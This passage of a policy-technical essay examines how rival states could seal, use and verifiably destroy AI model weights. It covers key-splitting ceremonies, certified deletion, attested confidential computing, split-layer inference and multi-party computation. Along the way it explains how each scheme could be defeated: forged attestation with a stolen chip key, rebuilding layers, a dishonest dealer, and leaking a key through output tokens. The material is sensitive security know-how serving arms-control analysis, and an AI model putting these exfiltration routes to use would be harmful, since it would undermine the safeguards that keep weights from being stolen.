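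Zcash's Orchard pool, which opened in May 2022 and came to hold most of the hidden coins, uses proofs that need no ceremony and no such secret, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026). The proofs in the older Sprout and Sapling pools still depend on a ceremony, as *Trusted setup ceremonies* explains. Orchard had a counterfeiting flaw of its own, which the security researcher Taylor Hornby found on 29 May 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. Developers fixed it within days. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw, but say that cryptography alone cannot settle the question.

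On 28 July Zcash opened a replacement pool and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. A "turnstile" limits how much can leave Orchard, which should keep counterfeit coins from inflating the total supply (The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026)). Model weights have no equivalent check, because a hidden copy never has to pass a point where it would be counted, as coins do when they enter or leave a pool.

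### Trusting only your own torch

The public had to trust that at least one of six strangers was honest, while Todd had to trust only himself. If he had destroyed his piece, and nobody had copied it first, the other five could not rebuild the private key. Wilcox had recruited him partly for this reason, telling him that taking part would give him the best view for criticism. Each rival state in a two-way split likewise has to trust only itself.

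This depends on the scheme needing every piece. Had any four of the six pieces been enough, three people would have had to destroy theirs, which is the same number that could block the key's use. Suppose again that each operator has an independent 20% chance of secretly keeping a copy:

| Pieces needed | Chance the key survives, to an outsider | Chance it survives, to an operator who destroyed their own piece |
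|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.006% | 0 |
| Any four of six | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The second row is worse than it looks when the holders are split between rivals, because those on the same side would probably either all keep copies or all keep none. Under the nested split, China has to supervise the officials who destroy its shares, but it doesn't have to trust any American.

Like the public, third countries such as India could not check whether either side had destroyed its shares. India might still believe that an American model was gone, since China would have an obvious motive to destroy its half of the key. That reasoning fails if the two rivals secretly agree to keep all their models. A country worried about this could ask for a share that every unsealing requires, but each additional required share makes the model easier to lose. If 17 holders each have a required share and an independent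 5% chance of losing it, the chance of losing the model by accident is 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%.

Todd's confidence also depended on the private key never having existed in one place. The simple sealing ceremony doesn't meet this condition, because its machine holds the complete data key when it generates the key and again at the rehearsal, and somebody could copy the key either time.

The layered seal does better, because no device ever holds both countries' keys. If China later destroys every copy of its key, it can be sure the sealed file is unreadable, provided the cipher is sound and nobody stole the key beforehand.

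The comparison with Zcash breaks down for the weights themselves, because plaintext copies exist before the ceremony and every later unsealing creates another.

### Why no message can prove that data is gone

Suppose an inspector wants a holder to prove, by sending messages, that it has deleted the share 13. A dishonest holder can first write 13 on a piece of paper, then delete the share and answer exactly as an honest holder would. Copying ordinary data leaves the original unchanged, so both holders send the same messages, and the inspector cannot tell them apart whatever questions it asks or calculations it demands.

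Cryptographers call a proof that data was deleted certified deletion, and *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes it as "simply impossible" without quantum physics. The proof-of-retention checks for archived models work because a company that has lost the file can't answer them. No similar check exists for deletion, because keeping a copy never stops a company from answering. An inspector therefore needs some physical fact that limits where a copy could be.

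### Filling a device's memory

Perito and Tsudik (2010) used the limited memory of small devices to prove that old data had been erased. They had in mind cheap embedded devices, such as those in cars and railways, whose operators want to be sure that no malicious code remains. A verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device must then show that it has stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has no room left for its old data.

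For example, a device might have 64 kilobytes of writable memory that holds a 32-byte key share. The verifier sends 64 kilobytes of random data and asks for it back. To keep the share, the device has to discard 32 bytes of the random data and guess them later, with a 1 in 2^256 chance of guessing correctly. A device that kept only two bytes of the share would succeed about once in 65,536 attempts, and 240 of the share's 256 bits would still be unknown.

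Sending that much data can be slow. Filling the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s over a ten-gigabit line would take about 17 minutes. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed sending a short random number instead, from which the device must calculate enough values to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for a few of those values and gives the device little time to answer, as *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) explains.

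A related method, proof of space, lets a server show that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. It is a poor fit for erasure because a server needs roughly m × log m units of memory to prove that it has filled m units, according to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). Ignoring constant factors, a server with a billion units could prove that it had filled only about 4% of them, leaving plenty of room for a key.

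Filling a device's memory with random data doesn't prove that the old contents are gone if the device has help. It could send the random data to a nearby computer, keep its old contents, and fetch the answers when asked. Until 2019, every such protocol assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) considers distant helpers, which a verifier can rule out by timing the replies. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an answer that arrives within 100 nanoseconds of the question came from no more than 15 metres away. A helper in the same room could still cheat, so the parties would also have to search the room or shield the device.

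The verifier also has to know how much memory the device has. A manufacturer working for one of the rivals could add a hidden chip, and even ordinary solid-state drives contain spare cells that users can't reach. The method therefore works better for a simple device that both sides have taken apart than for a rack of AI chips. It also shows only that this device no longer holds the share, so someone could still have a copy on paper.

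### Modules, furnaces and witnesses

A hardware security module can overwrite its keys, either on command or when its sensors detect that someone is opening the case. Engineers call this zeroisation. It is most convincing as proof of destruction when the module generated the key itself and cannot export it, because the module then holds the only copy. But if such a module breaks, its key share is lost for good. To avoid this, IANA exports encrypted backups of the DNS root key from its modules, and wiping a module does not erase those backups.

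A rival watching zeroisation sees only a message from the device that the key has been erased. A badly designed or tampered module could display the same message while keeping the key. Burning the module afterwards removes this doubt, but backups of the key may still exist.

An official could fool the witnesses by burning a blank card and keeping the real one. A test beforehand would catch this. If the parties have split a private key, the official can use the card, together with other holders, to decrypt a test number without displaying the card's share of the key on a screen. If the result is correct, the card must contain a working share, and the witnesses can keep it in sight until it burns.

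After that, the witnesses know that one real copy is gone, as Peck did with the memory chips in Colorado, but they don't know whether anyone made another copy earlier.

### Certified deletion with photons

The drawer argument doesn't apply to unknown quantum states, because nobody can copy them. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this fact in 2020 to design an encryption scheme in which the recipient can prove it has deleted the ciphertext.

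A single photon can carry a 0 or a 1 in its polarisation, using either of two settings, upright or diagonal. Measuring it in the setting that the sender used gives the right bit. Measuring it in the other gives a random answer and destroys the original bit. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The sender prepares, say, 200 photons carrying random bits, half of them upright and half diagonal in a random order that only the sender knows.
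2. It uses the upright bits to scramble the message and sends the photons with the scrambled text.
3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in the diagonal setting and returns the results.
4. The sender checks the answers for the 100 photons that really were diagonal.

A recipient who follows the instructions gets all 100 right and destroys the upright bits in the process. A recipient who measured everything upright, to save the message for later, would have to guess the diagonal answers and would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of passing. Cheating on just ten photons would succeed about 6% of the time, because each one has roughly a three-in-four chance of passing. To guard against this, the sender mixes the upright bits together so that knowing a few of them reveals practically nothing.

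*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) defines the guarantee for public-key versions as a game. The server holding the ciphertext first hands over a deletion certificate. If the certificate is valid, the server receives the decryption key, and it must still be unable to tell what the message was. Ordinary encryption cannot offer this, since anyone who saved the ciphertext could read it once the key leaked.

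*Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* explains that a dishonest recipient who already has the decryption key can read the secret and then still produce a valid deletion certificate. The paper shows that a scheme that prevented this would be equivalent to a "quantum seal", a message that reveals whether anyone has read it, and notes that cryptographers have proved fundamental limits on such seals.

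This severely limits the method's use to rivals. China generates its key shares as ordinary numbers, so it could copy them before encoding anything in photons, and the Americans could not detect this from a certificate. The method would work better for a spare share that China encrypted and left with a neutral country, which could later prove that it had deleted the spare without reading it. But China could get nearly the same result by encrypting the spare normally and destroying the key. The quantum certificate adds protection only if that key might leak afterwards.

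There are practical obstacles too. Companies already sell equipment that exchanges keys by sending photons prepared in this way, but the neutral country would have to store the photons' states until someone wanted them deleted. The best laboratory memories have held quantum states for hours, not decades. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that Broadbent and Islam's scheme also needs a fresh key for every use, at least as long as the message. That is easy for a 32-byte share, but a one-terabyte model would need at least a terabyte of key, as with the random pad.

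Recent theory has relaxed some of these requirements. In the scheme from September 2026, the party uploading the message sends only ordinary data. As a result, an attacker with unlimited computing power could probably still recover the message, because ordinary data "cannot be deleted" and the saved exchange determines the quantum state. In October, *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) presented schemes whose size grows only in proportion to the message. Some of them let anyone check the certificate, so a third country could verify a deletion for itself.

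## Using sealed weights without handing either side a copy

Each time the parties decrypt the model, they risk someone copying it, because nobody can prove that every copy of ordinary data has been deleted. The unencrypted weights are on some machine while the model is in use, and afterwards each side has to trust that the other kept no copy. Suppose each unsealing carries a 2% chance that somebody copies the weights. If the parties unseal the model once a year, the chance of at least one copy within 20 years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A single unsealing would raise the chance that a hidden copy exists after a very good search from 2.4% to 4.4%.

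The parties may still want to use the model. Safety researchers could test whether new methods of detecting dangerous behaviour work on a model known to be capable. Governments might want to use it in an emergency, such as an epidemic. If the agreement collapses, each state will want its own model back.

In an emergency, people mainly need quick answers. Researchers may need more. Scher and Thiergart note that good evaluations can involve fine-tuning a model and comparing it with related ones, and they warn that securing this kind of access could be much harder than securing a fixed set of questions. A state leaving an agreement that has collapsed wants the weights themselves, so restricted use will not satisfy it.

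For research and emergencies, the parties could avoid ordinary decryption by decrypting the weights only inside chips that hide them from the chips' owner, giving each side some of the model's layers, or running the model on pieces of the weights that look like random numbers.

### Decrypting only inside named chips

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read anything in memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt its memory and block the administrator's access. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI developer, explains that AI also needs this protection on the GPU, because weights and prompts pass through the GPU's memory. Recent data-centre GPUs provide it, and Cohere sells a service that runs on them.

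A reference architecture from NVIDIA uses the same technology to let a company run somebody else's model on its own machines. The model arrives encrypted, and the hardware gets the key only after showing that it is running the approved software. NVIDIA writes on its developer site that the biggest risk for model providers is theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner. A state hosting a sealed model would be in that owner's position, with far more resources.

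Two governments that each hold half of a data key could adapt the method as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a private key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. Each government sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash together with both numbers, so that nobody can replay an old answer. This is called attestation.
3. Each government checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program both have approved.
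4. Each government encrypts its half of the data key under the chip's public key and sends it.
5. The chip combines the halves in protected memory and decrypts the weights there.

Neither government sees the other's half of the key. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in small devices, adds protection by encrypting the model's key together with a hash of the approved application, so that no other device can use the package. Tessera does this with RSA, so states sealing a model for decades would want a quantum-resistant replacement.

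In Tessera, the manufacturer generates each device's private key or loads it into the chip. A manufacturer that kept a copy could read anything sent to that chip. If the United States obtained one such key from NVIDIA, it could imitate the chip in software, sign the hash that China expected, and collect the Chinese half of the data key. With a Chinese chip, China could collect the American half in the same way. Using both kinds of chip would increase the risk, because each would hold readable weights and a thief would need to break only one.

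The owner can also attack the chips directly. Researchers with physical access to commercial confidential-computing hardware have defeated its protections. Scher and Thiergart doubt that weights locked to particular chips would stay protected if someone tried to extract a chip's private key, unless the makers harden the chips substantially.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose such hardening, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second, secure processor that controls everything going in or out. The secure processor could block weights from leaving unless they were encrypted so that only specific other devices could read them. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe its secrets and blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The design would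 be open source so that rivals could audit it.

When Petrie and colleagues wrote, an effort was under way to build a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but the prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements. They were confident that some version would work but unsure how secure it could be. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are also cautious about security features built into chips. They cite "severe security challenges", including suppliers that a state doesn't trust, and think existing chips may need replacing.

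Anthropic describes confidential inference as one part of a broader effort to secure its models. Rival states would also need other protections. The most useful is probably a room that both sides guard, so that nobody can take a chip to a laboratory. K3 would need a few dozen chips, which would fit in a small room by data-centre standards. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a data centre both sides could trust was one to six years away. They suggested limiting how much information could leave it and using on-site staff with little outside contact.

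Even with better chips, attestation shows only which program is running, not whether it is harmless. An approved program limited to 10,000 tokens a day, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could output at most about 21 kilobytes a day, since each token carries at most 16.6 bits. At that rate, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take more than 130,000 years. But the data key is only 256 bits, which fits in 16 tokens. If the United States kept the encrypted file, a bug that printed the key would give it the whole model. A separate processor should therefore handle the key, and the program that runs the model should have no access to it.

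### Giving each side some of the layers

A language model processes text in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. China could run the first 30 layers of a 60-layer American model and send the result to the United States, which would run the other 30. Both countries would have to take part in producing every token.

This would be fairly fast even across an ocean. A list of 7,000 two-byte numbers is only 14 kilobytes. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart, and light in optical fibre covers roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 0.11 seconds. One conversation could therefore run at up to nine tokens a second, faster than most people read.

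*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) describes a real system that ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B across the internet, with the model's owner keeping the first and last of its 32 layers. For a 50-token answer, speed fell from 38 tokens a second on one machine to 4.3 when a remote server ran the middle layers, and to 1.2 when two servers divided them. Three copies of each server did the same work so that the owner could compare their results.

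Shrestha and colleagues argue that the servers can't reassemble the model as long as one of them stays honest. But in their setup, the model's owner already had the whole model and handed out pieces of it. If two rivals sealed an American model this way, China would permanently hold half of it in readable form, and the United States would hold the other half.

Either side could then try to rebuild what it lacks. If a layer only multiplied its input by one number, an observer who saw 2 go in and 6 come out would know the number was 3. A layer that multiplies a list of 7,000 numbers by a 7,000-by-7,000 grid has 49 million weights, and an observer with 7,000 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs could solve for all of them. Real layers also contain steps that ordinary algebra can't undo, but a state could train replacement layers until they gave the same results. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability,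 Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) mentions severe attacks on schemes of this general kind. Some recovered weights that a scheme had tried to hide by shuffling, and others reconstructed users' inputs.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a lopsided version, in which an internationally monitored data centre runs a small but crucial part of the model, perhaps one layer, and the rest runs elsewhere. This would make monitoring cheap, but a single layer is the easiest part to replace. They accept that the scheme works only if the monitored part is very hard to reverse engineer or imitate. The monitored centre would also receive lists of numbers instead of text. To check what people were asking, inspectors there would need the text as well and would have to re-run a sample of the work on the full model, which would put a complete copy in one place again.

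A state could abuse this arrangement without breaking any hardware, by keeping its own layers forever and recording every list of numbers its rival sent. Destroying one half of the model would also fall well short of cryptographic erasure, because the surviving half would give its owner a head start on retraining.

### Running the model on shares

Secure multi-party computation, which Multichain's servers were supposed to use for signing, can also run a model without letting any party read its weights. Each side holds a share of every weight, and a single share looks random. The parties could make these shares at the sealing ceremony by adding a random pad to the weights instead of XORing them with it.

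Suppose the model has to multiply a weight of 5 by 4. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so the answer, 20, reduces to 3. The American server holds 9 as its share of the weight and 15 as its share of the 4. The Chinese server holds 13 and 6. The shares of the weight add up to 22, which reduces to 5, and the shares of the 4 add up to 21, which reduces to 4.

To add two secret numbers, each server just adds its own shares. Multiplying takes more work, because part of the answer comes from multiplying an American share by a Chinese one. Donald Beaver published the usual solution in 1991, which uses random numbers that a dealer prepares in advance:

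1. The dealer picks 7 and 11 at random and multiplies them to get 77, which is 9. It splits all three numbers, giving 2, 16 and 3 to the American server and 5, 12 and 6 to the Chinese server.
2. To subtract the random 7 from the weight, the American server computes 9 − 2 = 7 and the Chinese server computes 13 − 5 = 8. They exchange these and add them to get 15.
3. To subtract the random 11 from the other number, they compute 15 − 16 = 16 and 6 − 12 = 11. These add up to 27, which is 10.
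4. The American server computes 3 + (15 × 16) + (10 × 2) + (15 × 10) = 413, which is 5.
5. The Chinese server computes 6 + (15 × 12) + (10 × 5) = 236, which is 15.

The results, 5 and 15, are shares that add up to 20, which wraps around to 3, the right answer. The servers learn 15 and 10 from their exchange, but these reveal nothing without the dealer's 7 and 11. The dealer must use fresh random numbers every time, for the same reason that a developer can't reuse a random pad for a second model.

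A dishonest dealer can reveal the secret weights. If it gave the American server the 7, that server could add it to the 15 and get 22, which wraps around to 5, the secret weight. A neutral country acting as dealer would therefore have the same dangerous power as the neutral holder in a 2-of-3 split. The two governments could instead create the random numbers together, but this takes more computation.

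Models also use operations other than addition and multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. According to Das and colleagues, these operations account for most of the overhead of private inference. Several fast systems handle them with function secret sharing, in which the dealer gives each server a large one-time key for computing its share of the result from a masked number.

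### What a private token costs

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports the newest measured figures. Its system, running on two servers with one GPU each, took 5.1 seconds for one pass of 128 tokens through GPT-Neo, a small open model from 2021. SIGMA, a 2024 system, took 6.3 seconds on the same machines. FuseFSS needed 3.9 gigabytes of traffic and 66 gigabytes of one-time keys for that pass.

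Most results for larger models are older. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA, from 2023, was the first system tested on a model with 7 billion weights and needed about five minutes per token. Das and colleagues use a figure of 164 seconds, which excludes the time PUMA spends on the prompt.

| System | Parties | Model | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers | 7 billion weights | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
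| SIGMA (2024) | Two servers and a dealer | 13 billion weights | 38 seconds | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two, with no dealer | 7 billion weights | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Two servers and a dealer | GPT-Neo | 5.1 seconds | 3.9 GB, plus 66 GB of keys |

The rows are not a ranking, because the systems ran on different hardware and made different assumptions. Das and colleagues audited 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. The times for SIGMA and FuseFSS also exclude key preparation.

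Most of these systems solve an easier problem than sealing. They usually hide a client's questions from the company that owns the model, so one party already knows the weights. FuseFSS treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. A seal must hide the weights from everyone, which would add overhead.

Since 2024, the largest model anyone has run under full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues estimate how long a model with 405 billion weights, still less than half the size of Kimi K2, would take to produce each token. Their estimates are about 6.4 minutes with SIGMA's method, 2.6 hours with PUMA's and 13 hours with BumbleBee's. At those speeds, a 300-token answer would take 32 hours, a month and more than five months, respectively. SIGMA's method would also need 4.9 terabytes of keys for every token.

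That rules out most emergencies, but some research needs only short answers. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about four and a half days at 6.4 minutes each, plus the time to make and deliver the keys. Fine-tuning would take much more time and data traffic. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a small older model, takes about ten minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic per step, so a thousand steps would take about a week.

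Distance between the servers would slow the model further, because they have to exchange messages many times per token. If a token took 1,000 exchanges, servers in Washington and Beijing would spend nearly two minutes per token waiting for signals to arrive. The two servers would run faster in neighbouring rooms, with each government guarding its own.

A state that owns one of the servers gains little by opening it up, since the memory holds only its own shares. According to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), the method's basic assumption is that the servers are run by independent operators who don't collude. This is hard to guarantee when a single company rents all the servers, but the American and Chinese governments meet that condition about as well as any two operators could.

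Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems were designed for participants who follow the protocol and only try to learn extra information from it. A hostile government might not follow the protocol. If the Chinese server in the example reported 16 instead of 15 at the end, the answer would be 4 instead of 3, and the Americans would have no way to notice. Only four of the systems were designed to withstand this kind of cheating, and the extra checks slow the computation.

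### Who may open the seal, and for how long

Both governments should have to approve each use, because otherwise either could bypass the other's veto. Petrie and colleagues propose AI chips with two features that would help. Changing a chip's rules requires signatures from a quorum of authorised parties, and the chip stops working unless it is updated regularly, for example every three months.

For a sealed model, the approval could be a signed licence that identifies the program by its hash and the chips by serial number, and caps the number of tokens the model may produce. A token limit is safer than a time limit alone, because the owner of an isolated machine might be able to set its clock back. A time limit of three months would also be far too long. The chips could keep the data key only in memory that clears when they lose power, and both governments could approve each new session.

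A token limit also guards against distillation, which no form of encryption prevents. A billion words of answers is roughly 1.3 billion tokens, which would take more than 350 years to collect at 10,000 a day. For some tests, the parties could release only the score, which might also avoid spreading dangerous answers. A whole-number score between 0 and 100 carries less than seven bits of information, so it would be almost useless for copying the model.

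If one party refuses to approve a session, the model should stay sealed, because a fallback that let it run anyway would reward whichever government wanted a deadlock. Petrie and colleagues suggest a different default for chips, because owners might fear that compulsory updates would impose ever stricter rules. They would let any chip fall back permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size.

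This default is a problem in an emergency, when a less affected government could refuse or demand concessions. The parties could prepare by approving a narrow program in advance and leaving a neutral country with key halves encrypted for a particular chip. The neutral country would release them if the emergency and the request both met agreed conditions. But a chip owner that had already extracted the chip's private key would then need only the neutral country's cooperation to get the data key.

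Withdrawal would have very different effects depending on how the parties had been using the model.

| Method | What a departing state could keep | What its rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption inside named chips | The chips, if it hosts them, possibly with the key still inside | Refuse the next session, but not undo an extraction |
| Split layers | Its own layers in readable form | Refuse to run the other layers, but not stop their replacement |
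| Multi-party computation | Shares that look random | Delete its own shares, which erases the model |

The parties could cancel all licences on the day a state gives notice of withdrawal and cut power to the chips while inspectors from both sides are still in the building. A host that planned to seize the machines would presumably do so before giving notice, so the chips should never hold a key between sessions.
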